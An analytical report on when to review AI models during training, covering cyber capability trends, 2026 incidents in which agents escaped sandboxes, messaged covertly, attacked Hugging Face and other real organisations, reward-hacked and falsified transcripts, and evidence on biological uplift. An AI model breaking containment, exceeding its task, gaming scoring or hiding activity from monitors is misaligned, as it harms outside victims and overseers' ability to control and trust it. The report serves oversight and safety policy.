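
Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting points, and 15 more that he designed to be unable to learn the skill. In the first group, the component gave a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way. Howe then fixed his rule before testing it on new runs with different settings. The skill appeared within the predicted interval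 in 19 of 20 cases.

He also tried to make his own rule fail by building an artificial language in which the early component was useful for another reason. The rule then gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the skill could never appear. Combining two signals solved this problem.

Howe's result shows that an ability can appear abruptly and still be predictable, though the word "emergence" tends to conflate abruptness with unpredictability. Applying the method to a dangerous ability would be far harder. Finding and exploiting software flaws, for example, probably draws on many skills, and researchers would have to know which internal components to watch. For now, forecasts seem good enough to decide when to test a model, but not to replace the test.

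### Capability gained after pretraining

The forecasts based on computation mostly concern pretraining, but a model can become much more capable afterwards. Because reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks, the model can learn to check its work, try another approach after a failure, and persist through a long series of actions. Each of these habits makes individual steps more reliable, and as the table above shows, small gains in reliability per step greatly increase the chance of completing a long task.

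Wei and colleagues describe an early example, in which OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback and people rated its answers above those of much larger models. The effect of later training can also depend on a model's size. In one study that Wei and colleagues collected, training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but improved a model of roughly 100 billion. A developer that tried a new training method only on a small model might therefore misjudge its effect on a large one. Ruan and colleagues are more optimistic about predicting the effects of prompting methods. They used weaker models to predict how much stronger ones would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering.

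Tools can raise performance without changing a model's weights. Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in a software benchmark. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Some of that difference came from instructions written specifically for the benchmark, so the gain on an unfamiliar task might be smaller.

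Longer runs also improve performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let Claude Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each simulated network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that performance was still rising at that limit, so a tester with a smaller token budget would have recorded weaker results.

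A review at the end of pretraining is therefore not enough. The developer may clear a checkpoint, then train it for several more weeks on computer tasks and connect it to better tools. Even if the weights don't change, a correct result can become outdated. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, said in its comments on OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework that within a year of a model's launch, people would probably have better ways of enhancing it than any the evaluators had tried. Someone who stole the model would benefit from those methods too.

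### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of security exercises, which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in isolated test systems. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

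In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed substantially above both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

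The precise figures are somewhat uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they were too easy to show its limits. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do. However, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single earlier model was left out. AISI derived a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's separate measurements of software tasks.

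Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that skeptics of the claims about Mythos pointed to GPT-5.5's similar performance on a range of cyber benchmarks. If two companies reached about the same level within a short time, rapid progress across the industry seems a more likely explanation for the recent results than a sudden leap by one model. Either way, a developer that had relied on the November trend would have underestimated its next model.

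These trends compare successive models, so they show how much can change from one model to the next but not how ability grows within one training run. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model that arrives six months after its predecessor should handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. The old model's results would then be a poor basis for deciding how to contain the new one.

#### Two checkpoints of one model

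AISI also tested checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders. The first checkpoint completed the whole attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

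AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. If so, a test done before launch may be out of date for the version people end up using.

That conclusion is plausible, but ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% with 6 in 10, so the two intervals overlap heavily. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37).

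The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had never finished it. Even if the first checkpoint had also had ten attempts, 0 versus 3 successes would give a p-value of about 0.21. But both results point the same way, so a real improvement is probably a better guess than chance.

A reviewer who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in success rate from 30% to 60% would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, this could use more than 4 billion tokens per checkpoint. Comparing the number of steps completed would probably be more efficient, because a failed attempt that reaches step 30 provides more information than one that stops at step 5.

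In this example, a small improvement in the underlying skill may be enough to double the number of completed attacks. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, raising the success rate for the whole attack from 30% to 60% would require raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to about 98.4%.

### Growth between reviews

Reviews during training are worthwhile only if a model's abilities grow enough between reviews to make the existing security or containment inadequate, though the growth doesn't have to be sudden. AISI's results make such growth quite plausible for cyber attacks. It is harder to judge for chemical and biological weapons, because broad progress on benchmarks doesn't show how much more a person could achieve with the model's help.

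Sudden emergence would weaken the case for reviews at fixed intervals, because a dangerous ability could appear the day after a model passed one. SaferAI preferred testing at every doubling of computation rather than every fourfold increase, citing evidence that one important ability had fully emerged within a fivefold increase. With more frequent tests, a new ability would go undetected for less time, but it could still appear between tests.

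Even if abilities grow smoothly enough to forecast, developers may still need to interrupt training for tests, because small errors in a forecast become large ones over a long task. For example, a developer might predict that its model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, give or take three percentage points. The model's chance of completing the whole attack could then be anywhere from 25% to 48%. If the developer's threshold lies within that range, the developer has to test the model to know which protections it needs.

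SaferAI thought that the highest levels of risk would arguably arise only very late in a training run. If so, frequent reviews early in pretraining would mostly find nothing and waste time and computing power. Reviews would be more useful during reinforcement learning, when the model is gaining the ability to complete long tasks, and before internal deployment, when the developer is about to give it more access.

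## What have the incidents of 2026 shown about cyber harm before launch?

In 2026, AI models that developers were still training or testing broke into the computers of real companies. Some cases came to light late, one after about eight months. None came close to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, so they are poor evidence of how bad such an event could become, though better evidence of how one starts and which kind of review could have stopped it. In all of the reported cases the model itself did the damage, so they add nothing to the evidence on stolen weights or dangerous employees.

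### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case, because OpenAI and outside investigators both published long reports on it. It mainly involved a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself, and never meant to release it. In July, OpenAI was measuring its cyber ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model is given a software flaw and has to build a working attack. To prove it succeeded, the model must retrieve hidden data called a flag. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers with safeguards, took the same test without them and played a smaller part in the break-in.

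OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

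The agents could discuss their tasks because they had found a way to leave messages in a shared internal service. Previously unknown flaws in the same service gave them a route to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They found that agents often recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

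Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark by finding its solutions. Wijk and colleagues differ slightly, concluding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the software never made that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

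The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters on July 19. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

#### Warnings from May onwards

The technical report includes a long series of earlier signs.

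| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 to 26 | Tried to get around the internet restrictions during training, began leaving messages for one another, and reached the internet | An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant it was |
| June 26 to 27 | Took administrator control of the shared service during an ExploitGym test | Staff traced a security alert to the test and advised that it did not have to stop |
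| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the compromise, blocked the known routes, and restarted the cyber tests |
| July 8 to 13 | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| July 19 to 21 | Took control of a research cluster | Staff responded to an alert, linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on July 21 |

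Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI disclosed its part ten days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and eight weeks after agents first reached the internet.

Staff carried out a security review of a kind on July 5 and 6, when they examined the damaged service and closed the holes they knew about. But the people in charge did not yet understand that the models were actively looking for ways around the service, and the agents found another way out about a day after the tests resumed. A review that only confirms that known flaws are closed gives little protection against a model that can find new ones.

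OpenAI already had automated systems that monitor the reasoning a model writes out while it works, but they covered many training runs and not the evaluations involved in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Still, the agents wrote very openly about their plans, so a less refined monitor might also have detected something.

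#### What training contributed

OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that the model had learned some of this behavior. During one of the training runs that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task. Serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common. Some of this behavior earned rewards. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score, which made similar behavior more likely later.

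The strongest evidence from 2026 for reviewing models during training is that the behavior appeared in the records before the attack and was getting worse. A reviewer who read those records in June would have had good grounds for stopping the cyber tests, whatever the model's benchmark scores.

However, the evidence comes from OpenAI alone. METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope of the outside investigation on July 29, and it did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The investigators also could not query the main model. Shortly before that agreement, METR had called for broader independent investigations, including into whether misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

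Training records may also be less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though the changes they saw were all small tests of the falsification method. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings may concern different records, but a reviewer would want to know which records a model can change. The agents showed no tendency to falsify their written reasoning, which is probably why the investigators could reconstruct so much.

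### Anthropic's cyber evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, looking for similar cases. It found three incidents, involving six runs, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each incident, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had also mistakenly told the model that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

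Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs, it attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it continued the attack even after its reasoning eventually identified the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where anyone could download it for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early on, the model had correctly reasoned that uploading the software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

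An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic considers the model's behavior the closest to what the company wants, although the model had gone too far before stopping.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its search on July 23, found all three by the next day, notified the organizations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection seems fair, since Anthropic began its search only after another company's accident.

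Anthropic later found a fourth case. In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a cyber evaluation, according to SecurityWeek. The first search had left out the batch of transcripts that contained the case. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, about eight months later. It has since extended the search to 481 million transcripts without finding any more cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

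Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of coming across even one of the six. Reading samples by hand will therefore rarely find such cases, and an automated search can only find what people set it up to look for.

#### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had followed their instructions but misidentified their environment, and had reached the internet through an open path. They had used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Models from Meta and Google also reached real systems as a result of Irregular's tests. Because several developers had accidents with the same testing company, its test environments are a more likely explanation than a fault shared by all the models.

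The misconfigured environment made the harm possible, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the company was real. A better-behaved model would have done less harm. By September, Anthropic had become more critical of its models and its own testing, and acknowledged that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

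### Incidents in training and internal use

Other incidents happened in ordinary training rather than in tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's agents flooded a public wiki, DseWiki, with posts, and a moderator tried for six weeks to delete them. At the peak, the agents were posting much faster than the moderator could delete. According to Techzine, the agents also noticed that the moderator was working through the posts alphabetically, and made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Techzine blames a training process without sufficient safeguards. This was more a nuisance than a serious cyber attack, but an outsider had to deal with it for weeks.

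On September 20, an agent in another OpenAI training run got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. The harm was slight. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. It disclosed the case within about five days, much faster than in the earlier incidents. By then OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which capable models use tools, but its internet restrictions had failed again two months after it began to strengthen them.

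Outside critics disagree with OpenAI about how much interference with other people's systems is acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes Sean Heelan's view that a developer should carry out reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with those systems. Heelan considers any difficulty in giving that guarantee the developer's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some interference as long as the possible damage was limited and OpenAI could and did pay for it. The difference between these positions hardly matters for a query to a chatbot, but it would matter a great deal for a model whose escape could cause damage that no company could pay for.

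The real systems that models reached in training, testing or internal use also include a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Such an accident can therefore affect a public service as well as a technology company.

On July 20, a day before disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also reported that a model built for very long tasks had misbehaved during internal deployment. The model had been working on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*. OpenAI paused access to the model, and Attack Surface AI, a newsletter, uses the case to argue for rules on internal deployment. Staff were already using the model, so a review tied to public launch would have come after the problem.

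### The UK institute's tests

Two sets of tests by AISI give a better idea of how often a model will exceed its instructions, which the accidents don't show because they weren't designed as experiments.

In one test, AISI let models work on the live internet and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident from AISI's cyber testing that AISI reported on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions while running without its cyber safeguards. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a containment failure.

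Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%. This is far higher than the rate in Anthropic's records, but the two are hardly comparable because AISI counted any unsanctioned action by a model that was already online, while Anthropic looked for break-ins at real organizations, mostly in runs where the model never got online. AISI's result is more relevant to a reviewer deciding whether a model should have internet access at all.

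The other test was a simulation, so it could not harm outsiders. AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that others rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

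Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was four times as willing to attack, because the rate also depends on a model's ability to finish an attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol often tried and failed, most of the difference could be due to ability. The distinction makes little difference to possible victims, since completed attacks do the damage. A developer would need to know which it was, because it could respond to greater willingness with different training, whereas greater ability calls for stronger containment.

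In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest of the three models stopped after recognizing a real target. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against concluding much from three isolated cases. AISI's comparison suggests the opposite for OpenAI's models, with more advanced ones behaving worse. Neither is enough to establish a general trend.

In both tests, the models lacked protections that ordinary customers would have encountered. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. AISI's percentages are therefore more informative about the stages before launch, and shouldn't be read as the risk from the public product.

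### Would testing the finished model have been enough?

Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for developers, claimed on September 29 that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had argued in July that public launch was no longer the important barrier. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes his prediction that a smart misaligned model would do harm "during training or internal evals". Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants developers to give outside evaluators much deeper access.

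Apollo's claim is right about Hugging Face because OpenAI never planned to launch Internal Model 1, so there was never going to be a review before launch. This is a simpler reason than the one Apollo gives. The claim also holds for the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and for the training incidents, where the harm happened before there was a finished model to test.

Late tests can find this kind of behavior. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it deceived more than its predecessor, and that it tended to continue without the user's permission and to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The tests kept that version away from customers, but they could not undo anything the model might already have done inside the company.

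Apollo's claim also leaves open what an earlier review should include. Running ExploitGym on an earlier checkpoint would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and might have caused it sooner. The useful information was in the training records and the unexplained activity on OpenAI's network.

The rival view is that these were mainly containment failures, and that developers should isolate every model properly, regardless of how capable it tests. This view fits Anthropic's three July incidents very well. A much less capable model could have exploited the same weak passwords, so a more accurate capability score would have changed little. Checking the machines for internet access could have prevented all three incidents.

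It fits the Hugging Face case less well. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The sandbox's required strength therefore depended on how good the model was at finding such flaws. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

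The most useful kind of review differs between the cases.

| Case | Would a test of the finished model have prevented it? | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, because OpenAI never meant to launch the main model | Examining the training records in May and June; keeping the cyber tests stopped in July until someone had explained the agents' behavior |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | Unlikely, because Anthropic's auditing before release gave no warning | Checking the test environment for internet access; monitoring the runs live |
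| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | No, because the model was unfinished | A containment check before the evaluation; monitoring the run live |
| Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests | Unlikely, because the tests themselves led to the harm | A containment check of the testing company's systems |
| DseWiki | No, because the harm came from training | A containment check before the run; watching what the agents sent to outside sites |
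| OpenAI's training run of September 20 | No, because the model was still in training | A containment check before the run, with simulated attempts to get out |
| OpenAI's model for long tasks | Only if the test had come before staff began using it | A review before internal deployment |
| AISI's live-internet runs | No, because the actions happened during a test | Deciding beforehand whether a simulation could answer the same question |

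Most of these cases called for a check of containment, and the attack on Hugging Face also called for a look at how the model was behaving in training. Measuring dangerous abilities more often would not have been the best remedy in any of them. Developers still need at least a rough estimate of a model's ability before a test begins, so that they can choose the containment.

Evaluations often caused the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had removed safeguards to test what their models could do, then instructed the models to attack a target. Requiring such a test at every checkpoint would create many more chances for the same accident. Anthropic has concluded that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models. Even that might not be enough for a model that may be able to find unknown flaws, so reviewers might do better to begin with simulations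 on machines with no physical connection to the internet.

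## How strong is the case for chemical and biological risks?

People arguing about cyber attacks can examine the break-ins of 2026, but there is no comparable evidence for chemical and biological weapons. The closest public cases involve customers using models that Anthropic had already launched, and none shows a model contributing to an actual weapon. The argument for reviewing unfinished models therefore depends on how much a model would help someone make a weapon, how easily that person could get access to it before launch, and whether a developer can do something useful during training that it can't do later.

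In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of working scientists using Claude for possible biological weapons research. The company said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The same research could lead to a vaccine. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use.

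*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two cases. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. In the other, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application linked to a military research institute. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform involved automatically sent it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

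In both cases, the protection that worked was a classifier, and a stolen copy of the model would run without it. But the platform's fallback to other models weakens the case for guarding against theft, because securing one company's model achieves less when another company's model will answer the same question.

### From a test score to an attack

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Experts write the questions in these tests, including the widely used Virology Capabilities Test. A high score shows that a model can answer precise technical questions, but a beginner may not know which questions to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

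Scores can also be inflated. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test that uses relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used statistics to estimate each task's difficulty together with each model's ability. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. A reviewer comparing two checkpoints would therefore learn most from a fairly small set of hard tasks, though even these don't show whether a person could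 do the laboratory work.

#### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues tested that directly, in what they describe as the largest and longest trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers.

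The five tasks together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants worked only with a harmless one. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
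| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells growing, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). The evidence of a benefit was stronger for growing cells (p = 0.06 for all participants and p = 0.025 for regular attenders), but the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a benefit to count as significant. People with AI models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier than those without. Across the trial, they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

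Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so an estimate of 1.32 implies that about 8.7% of people with AI models would finish, with a plausible range of roughly 4.5% to 15.5%. The best guess is that the models helped modestly, but they may have had no effect or doubled the success rate.

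The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The results are fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but poor evidence against a smaller effect.

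Records of participants' activity suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model.

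Some of these weaknesses may have disappeared since the trial. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. More capable models, better training in how to use them, or software that links them to laboratory equipment could each produce a larger effect.

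An eight-week trial is also too slow to repeat for every checkpoint. Under a proposal described in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, researchers would record in detail how participants use a model during a trial, then match their successes and failures to benchmark tasks they could run cheaply on each new model. The idea resembles the uplift formula in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

#### What remains after the laboratory

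Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials, work out the tasks and connect them. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as "one small step" in a long process. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, design and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra says the whole process is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

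Researchers reach different conclusions partly because they study different parts of the problem. In an earlier study, RAND found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Models had improved in the meantime, but giving guidance is also a lower standard than changing the risk of an attack, because someone could have excellent instructions and still fail at the laboratory work, as most of the beginners in the trial did.

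### Who would gain from an unlaunched model?

The beginners who have the most to learn from a model are also the least able to steal its weights. The most capable states might be able to steal them, but a state with a weapons program already has trained biologists and laboratories. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not, by themselves, slow such a state. The argument from theft is therefore weakest for the kind of help CB-1 describes, basic assistance with known weapons.

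Beginners also have the easier option of downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Guerra's team at RAND tested a few of these models in 2026 and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of leading models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Someone with such a model on their own computer has little reason to steal a slightly better one. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026) reports a similar warning from Crimson Flare, which studied models that have no safeguards and can run offline. But Crimson Flare did not show that a beginner could build a working weapon with AI alone.

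Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to detect. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could find its five cases because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. It also describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is persuasive for cyber attacks, since a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw, but less so for biology, where defenders may need months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

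If open-weight models already provide dangerous help, an unreleased model adds risk only through what it can do beyond the best of them. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If that is still roughly right, stealing a model early would give the thief an advantage of about a year at most, provided that later open-weight models have the same dangerous ability.

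A year's delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of protection against biological attacks, including wider screening of orders for biological materials, monitoring of how people use AI models, and a faster response to outbreaks. Some of these will take years to build, so there is good reason to start now, and RAND argues against waiting until the risks are undeniable. The long build time is a weaker reason to stop a training run to test the model, because a test halfway through would give a few months' warning at best. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR, is working on ways to assess leading models while they are still in development.

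#### Help for trained people

Theft and insider misuse become more worrying when a model can add to the abilities of experts. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a safety report published with the models), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. These judgments can both be true because CB-2 now requires more than assisting a team. But the difference is one of degree, and Anthropic itself decides whether its model has crossed the threshold.

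A group with money, laboratories and some trained staff could both attempt a theft and use what it stole. An employee with biological training is also a worry, and developers need such people to test their models. The trial with beginners doesn't show how much a model would help trained people. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's answers, correct its mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, so they may benefit more.

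The possible scale of harm also matters. RAND (2026) concentrated on events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. Even a one-in-100,000 chance of 70 million deaths amounts to 700 deaths on average. This calculation can justify inexpensive precautions even without proof that models help attackers much. It can't show whether a month's delay is worthwhile, because estimates of how much the delay would reduce the chance of a pandemic are little more than guesses.

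### Models that design biological sequences

Some AI models produce genetic sequences instead of text. Scientists have already used such models to design new viruses, which infect bacteria, not humans. In its podcast about the strategy, RAND treats novel designs as a separate danger from uplift and from help getting around controls on materials.

The designed viruses show that models can produce something new that works, at least in a relatively simple case, but not that a model could design a virus that spreads among people. Researchers can safely test a virus that infects bacteria in an ordinary laboratory. An attacker would face far greater practical and personal risks in testing a new human virus, and without testing it would have to trust that the design worked.

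Using these specialized programs has normally required expertise, but general AI agents may change that. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents can manage the first steps of working with biological tools. They recommend targeted tests of whether agents can also design things with the tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the possibility in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents could approximate restricted tools using public papers, data and software. Agents might also help users restore abilities that a tool's developer had filtered out.

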